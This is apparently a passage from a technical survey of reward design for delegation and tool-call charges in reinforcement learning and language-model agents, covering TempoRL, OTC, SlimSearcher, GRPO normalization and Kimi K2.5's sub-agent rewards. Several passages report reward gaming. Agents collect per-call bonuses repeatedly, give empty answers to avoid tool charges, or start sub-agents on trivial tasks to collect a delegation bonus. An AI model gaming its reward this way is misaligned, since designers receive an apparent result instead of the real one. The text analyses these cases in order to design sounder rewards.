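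Some designers instead penalise the square of the motor command, as in the continuous version of Mountain Car. This is only a rough measure of energy use, because it favours long, gentle pushes whether or not a real motor would use less energy that way.

### Deciding how long to repeat an action

An agent can also make fewer decisions without a penalty for each one. In *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), the agent chooses an action and then the number of steps to repeat it. It keeps separate value estimates for actions and repetition lengths. The reward for a repeated action is the usual discounted sum of the rewards along the way, so the best achievable return stays the same.

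Repeating an action for several steps speeds up learning. A single update passes information about a distant reward back to earlier states, and the agent also learns from every shorter stretch within the repetition. A repetition of 4 steps contains 10 stretches, counting single steps and the full repetition.

On three small grids, an ordinary learner averaged 28 to 84 decisions per run, while a TempoRL agent averaged 5 to 8. In Mountain Car, the TempoRL agent needed about 50 decisions per episode, a third as many as an ordinary DQN. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the TempoRL agent learned to dodge cars and came close to the maximum of 34 crossings, while the ordinary agent managed about 25. In Lunar Lander, which needs constant correction, the TempoRL agent learned to make a new decision at almost every step.

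A TempoRL agent never hands over control, because it repeats its own chosen action until its next decision. It also has no lasting incentive to make few decisions. On one of the grids, the number of decisions began to rise again after about 6,000 training episodes, because the estimated values of several repetition lengths had become equal and the agent chose among them at random. Even a tiny penalty per decision would have broken those ties in favour of longer repetitions. A designer who wants fast learning can do without the penalty, but there is reason to add it if the finished agent must make few decisions, perhaps because each one requires an expensive sensor reading.

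### Managers that choose who acts

In a lazy-MDP, the agent chooses between acting itself and a single default. A manager only chooses which of several other agents acts. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, trained such a manager on a grid with walls. At each step it picked one of two agents that could already navigate. The agents could differ in error rate and in speed, which ranged from one to three squares per step. The manager observed where each choice led, but not the agents' individual moves.

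Its reward depends on the result of the step and on c, the cost of the agent it chose, which this section calls the delegate:

| Result of the step | Manager's reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 100 − c |
| Makes an ordinary move | −1 − c |
| Hits a wall | −10 − c |
| Episode ends without reaching the goal | −100 − c |

This combines a step penalty of 1 with a price for each delegate. Without discounting or collisions, a delegate that reaches the goal in n steps earns the manager

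100 − c − (n − 1)(1 + c) = 101 − n(1 + c)

so the manager should choose the delegate with the lowest n(1 + c). A free delegate that needs 14 steps earns 87. One that needs 10 steps earns 91 − 10c, which is also 87 when c is 0.4. If its cost is any higher, the four steps it saves are not worth the price.

In one set of experiments, the one-, two- and three-square agents cost 1, 4 and 7 per step, and in another the costs were reversed. The formula shows how strongly these prices affect the choice. On a straight run of 12 squares with no mistakes, n(1 + c) looks like this:

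| Agent | Steps | Costs of 1, 4 and 7 | Costs of 7, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square per step | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| Two squares per step | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Three squares per step | 4 | 32 | 8 |

With the first set of prices, the slowest agent is the best choice on an open route, and a faster one is worth choosing only if the slowest makes too many mistakes. The manager may also accept a collision if the route's other penalties are low enough. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a designer who cares about safety could increase the collision penalty or end the episode at the first collision.

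The trained manager earned more reward than one that chose between the two agents at random. It did best when at least one agent rarely made mistakes, and its results varied more when the agents were unreliable. Random choice is a weak comparison, and a fixed rule that always picks the better agent would be a harder test of whether the manager had learned when to switch.

The same researchers later changed what the manager is charged for. In Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, a delegate keeps control until it comes too close to a dangerous square, and only then does the manager have to intervene and choose again. If the manager intervenes ρ times, its reward for the episode is

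goal reached: 1 − tanh(νρ)
goal not reached: −tanh(νρ)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and ν sets how fast the penalty grows. With ν = 0.1, a success with two interventions receives a reward of 0.80 and a success with ten receives 0.24. Only successes receive more than 0, so the manager cannot gain by failing with few interventions.

This manager's reward does not penalize the delegate's steps, so the manager gets the same reward whether a delegate wanders safely for 50 steps or arrives in 12. The teams' paths were still optimal or nearly optimal in both length and number of handovers. The delegates' own training, which included a penalty of 1 per step, helps explain the short paths. If the delegates had not learned to take short paths, the manager's reward would give it no reason to prefer a fast one.

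*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) applied a similar reward to simulated driving, where the manager chose between a model of a human driver and an automated one. The manager had to intervene when the car went too fast or came too close to another vehicle, and the reward could weight each cause differently. In some cases, the team performed at about 187% of the level of its better driver alone. When one driver was much better than the other, the manager learned to rely on the better one.

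### Solvers of unequal skill and price

Language models differ widely in price, so choosing between them also means weighing what each one costs. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained a coordinator to choose among three models for school mathematics problems. The three models did not change during training. The researchers set their own prices for the experiment, in dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

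| Model | Correct answers | Price to read | Price to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 96.7% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.7% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The Ultra model could answer a question or pass it to the 3B model, which could answer or pass it to the 1B model. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each dollar spent subtracted 100, so one cent cancelled out one correct answer. Each handover added 5% to the cost of the model that finally answered. After three failed attempts at a question, the coordinator lost 1 and moved on.

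Over 32 questions, the coordinator earned a reward of 27.56, compared with 23.90 for always using Ultra. The coordinator spent 3.3 cents instead of 6.3 and answered 98.2% correctly instead of 97.1%. Its lower spending accounts for about 3.0 of the difference in reward, and the extra correct answers and avoided penalties account for the other 0.7. By the end of training, it mostly used the 3B model, sent a substantial share of questions to Ultra and almost never used the cheapest model.

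The set-up probably explains part of the gain in accuracy. Training reused stored answers, one from each model for every question, so asking Ultra again after a wrong answer produced the same answer and another charge. But the coordinator could try a different model. It was also told immediately when an answer was wrong, whereas a system in everyday use would need some way to check. The cost saving is the firmer result, though its size depends on the invented prices.

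Lu and colleagues then let any model pass a question to any other, and let several answer at once. The coordinator was charged for every answer, and an attempt succeeded if any answer was correct. This coordinator earned 25.20, still more than the 23.31 earned by always using Ultra under these rules. But the coordinator trained on the simple chain earned 28.70 on the same questions, at little more than half the cost. The freer system also allowed every route along the chain, so training had failed to find the best available policy. The added freedom made learning harder because the coordinator had to learn about 189 combinations of choices instead of 3.

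### Whose steps the reward counts

These designs differ in who is penalized for the delegate's work, which can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent can do a task itself in 20 steps, or use one step to hand it to a delegate that needs 25.

| Choice | Cost if the delegate works free | Cost if everyone's steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task itself | 0.20 | 0.20 |
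| Hands it over | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The agent hands the task over if it is penalized only for its own steps, but does the work itself if it is penalized for everyone's. Learning to delegate lowered the agent's penalty from 0.20 to 0.01 but raised the total number of steps from 20 to 26, so a designer who looks only at the agent's penalty would miss the increase. If the agent bears only part of the penalty for the delegate's steps, it switches to doing the work itself when that part reaches 76%.

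Leaving the delegate's steps out of the penalty can also make the results worse. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and the agent succeeds 90% of the time by itself, for an average of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 after penalties. If the delegate's steps aren't counted, handing over to one that succeeds only 75% of the time gives 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74, so the agent delegates and the success rate drops by 15 percentage points. If the delegate's steps were counted too, it would have to succeed more than 96% of the time for delegating to give the higher reward.

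| Design | What the delegating agent is charged for |
|---|---|
| Lazy-MDP | Its own actions, while the default works free |
| Fuchs manager, 2023 | Every step, plus the delegate's cost for that step |
| Fuchs managers, 2024 | Each intervention, while the delegate works free |
| *History Matters* | The answering model's cost, plus a fee per handover |

Penalizing only the agent's own actions makes sense when the default is a program that would be running anyway. If delegates use money, energy or computing time, it is safest to base each step's penalty on the resources the designer spends on it, whichever agent takes the step. The agent will still delegate when it should. If the delegate's penalty in the example were 0.002 per step instead of 0.01, handing over would incur a total penalty of 0.06 and the agent would still do it. For orchestrators of language models, the penalties also need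 to distinguish waiting time from total work, because sub-agents working at the same time can reduce the first while increasing the second. Similarly, an agent may escape penalties for side effects by having another agent cause them.

If the delegate learns from its own reward, it may have no reason to accept the work, so penalizing the delegator is not enough. Lu and colleagues showed this with two agents that took turns. On its turn, an agent could help the other, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the other's by 100. Each agent learned only from its own reward, and after 5,000 episodes neither ever helped, so both received 0.

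The researchers then gave each agent one unit of virtual money, which did not count as reward, and let the agent that wanted help offer it as payment. An agent that received the payment had to help, so the agents only had to learn when to pay. They learned to pay each other on every turn, and each earned a reward of 990 over 20 turns.

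## Charging language-model agents for tool calls

A charge per tool call penalizes acting, as in the lazy-MDP, and answering from memory is the default that carries no charge. The same rule therefore applies, and a call is worth making when it improves the expected result by more than the charge. This is hard in practice because the need for a search varies by question, and the designer rarely knows which questions a particular model can answer without one.

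### Why the calls multiply

An agent rewarded only for a correct final answer loses nothing by making an extra tool call, and the call occasionally corrects a wrong answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with such a reward, the number of rounds with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8. *CARE-PO* (2026) found unnecessary calls in more than 80% of attempts by a newer model family, Qwen3.5, on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants.

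Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project, isolates the choice in a small simulated environment with no language model in it. Without a tool, the agent answers easy tasks correctly 90% of the time, medium ones 50% and hard ones 10%. The right tool raises each figure to about 100%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a step penalty of 0.01, the agent called tools on almost every task, easy ones included. Srinivasan then added a charge per call and raised it:

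| Charge per call | Where the agent still used tools |
|---|---|
| 0 | Easy, medium and hard tasks |
| 0.10 | Medium and hard tasks |
| 0.30 | Hard tasks and some medium ones |
| 0.50 | Hard tasks |
| 1.00 | Nowhere |

The agent stopped using tools first on the tasks where they helped least, as the lazy-MDP rule predicts. A charge of 0.30 per call can matter even on medium tasks, where a tool adds 50 percentage points, because some tasks need two calls, for a total charge of 0.60.

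Srinivasan got the best results with a charge of 0.10, as scored by a measure that itself deducted 0.1 per call. The result is therefore no evidence of the best charge for other systems, but it illustrates the sound principle that the charge should match the actual burden of a call. Rewarding good calls worked much worse. When Srinivasan gave a bonus of 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool, the agent collected it repeatedly and made 8.1 calls per task.

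### Charging only for correct answers

The best-known method for language models is OTC, short for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, multiply the reward for correctness by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls, m, grows. In the version for PPO, the reward is

correctness × cos(mπ / (2m + c))

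where correctness is 1 or 0, and c sets how quickly the factor falls. Wang and colleagues set c to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 in their search experiments:

| Calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if correct | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Reward if wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplication acts as a *correctness gate*, so a rollout can earn reward for economy only if its answer is right. Adding the two parts could instead reward a model more for giving up than for trying. Suppose a model can answer a question only by searching four times, and even then succeeds 40% of the time. With addition, searching earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 on average, while giving up at once earns 0 + 1 = 1. With multiplication, searching earns 0.2 on average and giving up earns nothing. Wang and colleagues tried the additive form and found that the model did collect reward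 by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

The version for GRPO uses the fact that the model attempts each question several times. It keeps track of n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far for that question. When n is at least 1, the formula simplifies to

correctness × sin(mπ / (m + n))

This is 1 when m equals n. If the successful rollout with the fewest calls used two, a correct rollout with three calls receives 0.95 and one with four receives 0.87. Each extra call reduces the reward less when a question needs many calls.

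Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, a training method that rewards correctness alone. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine:

| Model and algorithm | Calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
| 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
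| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |

The paper's headline figures, 68.3% fewer calls and 215.4% higher "tool productivity" (correct answers per call), come from the first row. Productivity is a poor measure to rely on, since in the third row it rose by 51% even though the model lost almost five percentage points of accuracy. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, is worded more carefully and describes accuracy as comparable "especially for the larger models".

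The formula leads to some loss of accuracy. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time with one search and 72% without, its average reward is 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.69 with the search and 0.72 without. The gate stops the model from giving up, but the model can still get more reward by guessing when a guess is nearly as accurate as an answer based on a search.

### Comparing with the cheapest success

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained agents for web research, where one question can take dozens of calls. Their reward is a product of three factors:

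correctness × tool factor × length factor

Correctness is again 1 or 0. The tool factor compares a rollout with the cheapest successful one in the same group. If δ is the excess as a fraction of that cheapest cost, the factor is

2 / (1 + e^δ)

If the successful rollout with the fewest calls uses 4, a correct rollout with 6 calls gets 0.76, one with 8 gets 0.54 and one with 12 gets 0.24. The length factor does the same for the amount of text the model writes, since a model that searches less could otherwise write longer reasoning instead.

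On a model called Tongyi-DeepResearch, the method, which also included fine-tuning on economical examples, cut the average on GAIA from 20.6 rounds of calls to 10.6 while accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. Merely instructing the model to limit its calls brought the average down to 18.7 and lowered accuracy to 66.3%. Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the reward, using a second model, and tested on GAIA and on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online:

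| Reward | GAIA: accuracy, rounds | BrowseComp: accuracy, rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.9%, 20.1 | 32.8%, 47.2 |
| No comparison with the cheapest success | 64.1%, 25.4 | 33.9%, 74.1 |
| No correctness gate | 13.6%, 0.07 | 0.7%, 0.20 |

The last row is the clearest evidence for the gate. Without the gate, the model almost stopped using tools and replied at once with empty answers. The middle row gives more mixed evidence, because the extra 27 rounds on BrowseComp raised accuracy by about one point.

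The formula works badly when the lowest-cost successful attempt used no tools, because dividing by a cost of zero makes δ enormous. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the divisor, which prevents a division-by-zero error but still leaves δ enormous. A correct answer that took a single tool call therefore earns almost no reward, the same as a wrong answer. This may seldom matter in web research, where few questions can be answered from memory alone. A designer who reuses the formula for easier questions should add 1 to both costs or use a difference instead of a ratio.

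### A budget that grows with the task

Another way to avoid penalizing hard tasks for needing more calls is to allow some calls on every task without penalty. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to use 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Each training task has a reference solution, and the model can make 1.5 times as many calls as that solution, rounded up, before it is penalized. It gets 6 calls without penalty on a 4-call task and 15 on a 10-call task.

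Beyond the budget B, the penalty for a rollout with m calls is

0.15 × 0.5 × (m − B) / B

Making nine calls on the 4-call task lowers the reward by 0.0375. The main part of the reward gives up to 0.5 for carrying out the steps of the reference solution in a valid order, so each of the four steps adds 0.125. The penalty for three extra calls is therefore small compared with the reward gained if one of them completes a step. Abdelaziz and colleagues needed some penalty because rewarding completed steps encourages a model to make many calls on the chance that some will match. They kept its weight low to avoid suppressing exploration early in training.

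This design has no correctness gate and doesn't need one, because calls within the budget carry no penalty. A model that gives up after one call gets the same zero penalty as one that uses all six.

To test the slack, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4B model with a flat budget, equal to the number of calls in the reference solution, and again with no efficiency penalty at all:

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench |
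|---|---|---|
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 |

The flat budget did worse than no penalty on both BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests sequences of function calls, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The differences on BFCL deserve some caution because the score also changed by 6.4 points when the same researchers generated the training data with a different model. They regarded those results as within the noise.

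### Prices that differ by tool

A search in local files, a web search and a question to the user take very different amounts of time and patience. The formulas of Xie and colleagues allow a separate weight for each tool, but they set every weight to 1 and list this among the limitations of their work. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) gives an actual price list:

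| Tool | Price |
|---|---|
| Preference checker | 0.04 |
| File search | 0.06 |
| Web search | 0.08 |
| Code execution | 0.10 |
| Question to the user | 0.12 |

A single weight multiplies all the prices, so the designer can make the agent more or less thrifty without changing their proportions. The prices are assumptions set in advance, not measurements. They still show what a uniform charge would get wrong. Under a uniform charge, an agent gains by replacing two file searches with one question to the user, although on this list the two options cost the same. (A call that starts a sub-agent is a special case, because charging for it works against any reward for delegating.)

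Rewards can also penalize wrong answers given without a tool call. *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) describes a model that sorts search results and may look things up first. Each lookup subtracts a small amount from the reward, and a wrong answer without any lookup earns −1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a lookup subtracts 0.1 but always leads to the right answer. If a wrong unaided answer earned 0, the model should look things up whenever its confidence is below 90%. With −1 for that error, the threshold rises to 95%. The penalty discourages overconfidence, but a correct unaided answer still earns the most.

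Instead of charging for tool calls, a designer can set a hard limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each task comes with a budget and a list of tool prices, and the agent has to plan within them. This suits cases where money really is limited. But Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Act* that a fixed cap during training cuts off sound attempts at long problems, and that the abrupt ending makes it harder to tell which earlier calls were useful.

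### Why a small charge can push hard

Under GRPO, a charge of 0.01 per tool call can have a large effect, even though it is only a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. This is because training depends on each rollout's score relative to its group, called its *advantage*, rather than on the reward itself.

Here are two groups of four rollouts, one with all answers correct and one with all answers wrong:

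| Calls | Reward if all are correct | Reward if all are wrong | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.02 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −1.34 |

In the first group, the average reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the best rollout gets an advantage of 0.015 / 0.0112 = 1.34. A charge of 0.1 or 0.0001 would give the same four advantages. Subtracting the average removes the correctness reward, which all four rollouts share, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the charge. *APR* (2026) makes the same point about charges for answer length, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls this the normalization-amplification problem.

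For comparison, the only success in a group of four attempts gets an advantage of +1.73. An attempt that makes three fewer calls on a question the model always answers correctly therefore gets almost as large an advantage as one that solves a problem the other three attempts failed to solve.

The problem is worse in the group where all four rollouts are wrong. The rollout that stopped after one call gets an advantage of +1.34, so training reinforces giving up quickly on questions the model can't yet answer. A correctness gate prevents this by giving all four rollouts a reward of 0, which makes their advantages 0 too.

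The charge has almost no effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, but it has its full effect when the answers are all right or all wrong. For example, if a rollout with four calls succeeds in a mixed group and rollouts with one, two and three calls fail, the success gets +1.73 and the failures get −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60.

The gate leaves the all-correct groups as they were, and this can teach a model to skip calls that it should make. Suppose searching always leads to the right answer, and skipping the search does so 95% of the time. With a charge of 0.01, searching earns 0.99 on average and skipping earns 0.95, so the model should search. Now take groups in which two rollouts search and two skip:

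- In about 90% of these groups, all four answers are right. Each rollout that skipped gets +1 and each that searched gets −1.
- In nearly all the others, one rollout that skipped is wrong. The two that skipped then average −0.57, and the two that searched get +0.57.

Across all the groups, skipping has an average advantage of +0.85 and searching −0.85, so training pushes the model towards the choice that earns less. In groups of this make-up, training favours searching only when skipping gives a wrong answer more than about 37% of the time, even though searching earns more on average once skipping fails more than 1% of the time. Larger groups weaken the effect but do not remove it. With 16 rollouts, half of them searching, skipping still has an average advantage of +0.58 in the original case.

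The simplest fix is to subtract the average and leave out the division, as *Learning When to Think* does. In the example, skipping then averages −0.02 and searching +0.02, so training correctly favors searching, by a suitably small margin. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the same change outside tool use. Leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

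A second repair, which *APR* recommends following the DAPO method, is to drop every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The filter must be based on correctness rather than total reward, because the charge makes total rewards differ even when the answers don't. The charge then acts only as a slight preference among rollouts in mixed groups. The drawback is that the model no longer learns to make fewer calls on questions it always gets right, where saving calls would be safest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the three algorithms differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation, so a designer can often make either repair by changing a setting in existing software.

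### How models come to avoid tools

Chen and colleagues argue that a strong charge early in training can discourage a model from exploring tools. They don't measure this directly, but the arithmetic supports them. Before training, a model may write poor queries and misread the results, so that one search raises its success rate only from 20% to 22%. Under OTC's factor of 0.87, searching then earns an average reward of 0.19, while guessing earns 0.20. After practice, the same search might raise success to 60% and earn 0.52, but a model that stops searching early never gets that practice. An energy charge kept the beginner robot standing still for the same reason.

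The best measurement of tool avoidance shows it appearing late in training. *CARE-PO* reports that a 27B model trained with OTC's reward fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300, while 9B and 4B models did not collapse during training. OTC has a correctness gate, so a gate alone does not prevent the collapse. The larger model can probably answer more questions from memory, which gives it more all-correct groups, where the rollout with the fewest calls gets the highest reward. OTC's reference point may add to the pressure, because it is the fewest calls on record for a question, and one lucky guess without tools sets it permanently to zero.

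A model can also learn to make fewer calls when the designer rewards each call for being useful. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a second model to score every call between 0 and 1 according to whether it was necessary and well formed. They initially normalized all the scores in a group together. Later calls tend to score lower because they inherit errors from earlier ones, so this method penalized long sequences, and the model learned to make few calls rather than useful ones.

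Suppose two rollouts make two calls each, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 in one and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. The average is 0.65, so both second calls fall below it, and the model learns to stop after the first. Ma and colleagues therefore compared each call only with calls at the same position in other rollouts. The second call that scored 0.5 is then above average for second calls. With this change, the average number of calls rose from 2.36 to 2.72 and accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

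In their other tests, the results depended on the definition of a good call. When the scores covered only how well formed a call was, a 3B model made almost four calls per question and answered 31.1% correctly. When they covered only whether a call was necessary, it made 2.8 calls and reached 32.3%, and with both it made about as many and reached 34.9%. The scores helped at a weight of 0.05, but at 0.3 accuracy fell to 30.6%, below the 32.8% of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

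### Charging less where the model still fails

Chen and colleagues' own method reduces the charge on hard questions. In every group of 16 rollouts, they forbid tools in at least two, so training always includes some evidence of what the model can do unaided. They then define the difficulty d of a question as the share of rollouts that fail, and multiply the reward of each rollout by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−(m − n))

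where m is its number of calls and n is the fewest calls in a correct rollout. If 14 of the 16 rollouts succeed, one call more than necessary multiplies the reward by 0.45. If only 2 succeed, the factor is 0.92. The charge is therefore weak at the start of training, when most rollouts fail, and grows as the model improves.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, a 7B model trained this way made 1.99 calls per question and scored 54.1 for matching the correct answer. Without the adjusted reward, it made 3.49 calls and scored 51.2. On a set of mathematics problems, the number of calls hardly differed (1.03 and 1.06), but accuracy was 90.0% with the adjustment and 87.6% without it.

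The formula has a flaw that a designer should fix before copying it. The factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so it is safe only for rewards that are never negative. Chen and colleagues give a reward of −1 to rollouts with a faulty format, but in the group with 14 successes, a badly formatted rollout with one extra call gets −0.45.

*CARE-PO* replaces the moving reference point with a fixed one, a budget set for each task before training according to its difficulty. It also sets a minimum number of calls. The penalty for a call depends on a chosen level of effort, so a user can switch one trained model between sparing and thorough tool use. The number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes. On new questions, most of which needed two facts, success did not fall significantly for the 4B and 27B models. The 9B model, which cut its calls the most, lost accuracy.

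Gating helps less in some systems than in *SlimSearcher*. In *AgentMath* (2025), a model that solves competition problems by running code averaged 60.2% with no reward for efficient tool use, 61.4% when all answers could earn one and 62.6% when only correct answers could. The number of calls rose slightly, from 5.7 to 6.2 and 6.3 respectively, so the reward did not reduce tool use. How much a missing gate hurts seems to depend on how much of the total reward a model can collect without solving anything.

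### Setting up a charge

No experiment compares all these choices, and most of the models have 3 to 30 billion parameters. The following order of work fits the results so far.

1. Measure what the tools are worth. Before adding a charge, run each training question several times with tools and several times without. If tools don't yet improve the success rate on questions that should need them, the model has to learn to use them first.

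2. Set the price from real costs. A designer who would give up one correct answer to save 50 web searches should charge 0.02 for each. Slower or more expensive tools should cost more in proportion, and calls that interrupt a person should probably cost the most. Where reference solutions exist, leave the calls they need free and allow about half as many again.

3. Gate the charge. Multiply it into the reward for correctness, or apply it only above a free budget, so that a wrong answer never earns more for being quick. Add penalties for format errors separately, after the multiplication.

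4. Calculate a few advantages by hand. Take a group with all answers right, one with all answers wrong and one with both, and put them through the exact formula that the training software uses. If the all-right group gives advantages above 1 for saving a call, leave out the division by the standard deviation. Include a case in which the cheapest success used no tools.

5. Begin late and raise the charge slowly. A reasonable starting point is when the success rate with tools has levelled off clearly above the rate without them. The evidence for waiting is indirect, since none of these works trained the same model with an early and a late start. Weighting the charge by the success rate on each question, as Chen and colleagues do, has a similar effect and needs no date.

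6. Log the parts separately. For each question, record the task reward, the charge, the number of calls to each tool and whether the answer was right. Across the whole run, plot the share of rollouts with no calls and the share of groups in which every answer is right. The average number of calls can fall because the model has dropped useless searches or because it has begun to guess, and only the success rate on questions that need a tool tells the two apart. Keep a set of such questions out of training, for example about events after the model's training data ends, and lower the charge as soon as success on them drops. The collapse of the 27B model came after 300 steps, so a healthy start is no reason to stop watching. Lasting damage to the model's skills needs separate tests after training.

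## Rewarding an agent for starting sub-agents

An orchestrator that can start sub-agents often works alone instead, searching and reading one page after another even when several agents could do parts of the task at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the model of that name, calls this *serial collapse*. Some designers counter it with a reward for delegating, the opposite of a penalty per tool call.

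### Why the task reward may not be enough

Suppose an orchestrator answers 40% of questions correctly by itself. It is inexperienced at delegating and gives its sub-agents vague instructions, so with their help it gets only 30% right. With practice at delegating, it could reach 60%. If the reward depends only on correct answers, the orchestrator learns to stop delegating before it gets that practice. Early penalties for tool calls discourage tool use in the same way.

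Comparing rollouts in groups makes it harder for an orchestrator that rarely delegates to recover. If it delegates in 5% of its rollouts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no delegation, and therefore no evidence about what delegation can achieve. If it delegates in 1%, the share is 92%.

A reward for correctness also ignores time, so an orchestrator gains nothing by using helpers to finish sooner.

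How much delegation helps at the start of training depends on the model. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several models on BrowseComp with and without sub-agents. Ling-3-Flash, the smallest of the untrained models, scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with sub-agents, while three larger models gained 6 to 9 percentage points. A reward for correct answers would therefore encourage the larger models to delegate from the start, but not Ling-3-Flash.

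### The Kimi K2.5 reward

Moonshot trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The reward for a rollout is

λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, is the task reward, which measures the success and quality of the result. The other two are shaping terms. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for starting sub-agents and r_finish according to the share of them that complete their tasks. Moonshot lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task reward remains by the end.

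The parallel term gets the orchestrator to try delegating. By itself, it would encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The finishing term reduces the gain from doing so, because sub-agents with impossible instructions don't finish.

An invented example shows the extent of this protection. Let r_parallel be the number of sub-agents divided by 10, capped at 1, with weights λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.3. The table gives the average reward for the inexperienced orchestrator described above.

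| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the parallel term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Delegates 4 real tasks, of which 3 finish | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Starts 10 sub-agents on impossible tasks, then works alone | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Starts 10 sub-agents on trivial tasks, then works alone | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With the parallel term alone, the orchestrator earns the most reward by starting ten sub-agents and ignoring them. Adding the finishing term makes real delegation earn more than assigning impossible tasks. But trivial tasks still earn the most, because a task such as "reply with OK" always finishes.

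Lowering the weights to zero removes the gain from delegating trivial tasks, but an orchestrator that spent its early training on them still hasn't learned to delegate real ones, so a designer should read a sample of the delegated tasks while the weights are high. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a shrinking bonus, like a small tool penalty, keeps its full effect in groups where every answer is right. The designer has to lower the weights all the way to zero or leave out the division.

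Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents, which are copies of earlier versions of the model. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which sub-agents worked well, so treating their answers as part of the environment avoids having to divide the credit. Moonshot also wrote training tasks, such as searching many independent sources, that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. The instructions for these tasks do not tell the model to work in parallel.

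### Critical steps

To measure how long a team takes, Moonshot divides a rollout into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents that run at the same time. The next stage begins when the slowest of them has finished, so the length of the rollout is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

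Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The team takes 1 + 4 + 6 + 10 + 1 = 22 steps in total, but only 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the 10-step job into two jobs of 5, the longest branch takes 6 steps, and the critical steps fall to 1 + 6 + 1 = 8.

| Arrangement | All steps | Critical steps | Ratio |
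|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents of 4, 6 and 10 steps | 22 | 12 | 1.83 |
| The 10-step job split into 5 and 5 | 22 | 8 | 2.75 |
| The same split, with 2 extra steps in each half | 26 | 9 | 2.89 |
| The first arrangement plus a useless 10-step sub-agent | 32 | 12 | 2.67 |

The third row is more realistic, since both halves may require reading the same background material. The split still saves three critical steps but adds four steps of work.

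Moonshot limits the critical steps in a rollout rather than including them in the reward. With a limit of 10, only the two arrangements that split the long job would fit. The limit still favours parallel work after the bonuses reach zero. However, it doesn't count most of the sub-agents' steps, so the orchestrator isn't penalised for the useless sub-agent in the last row.

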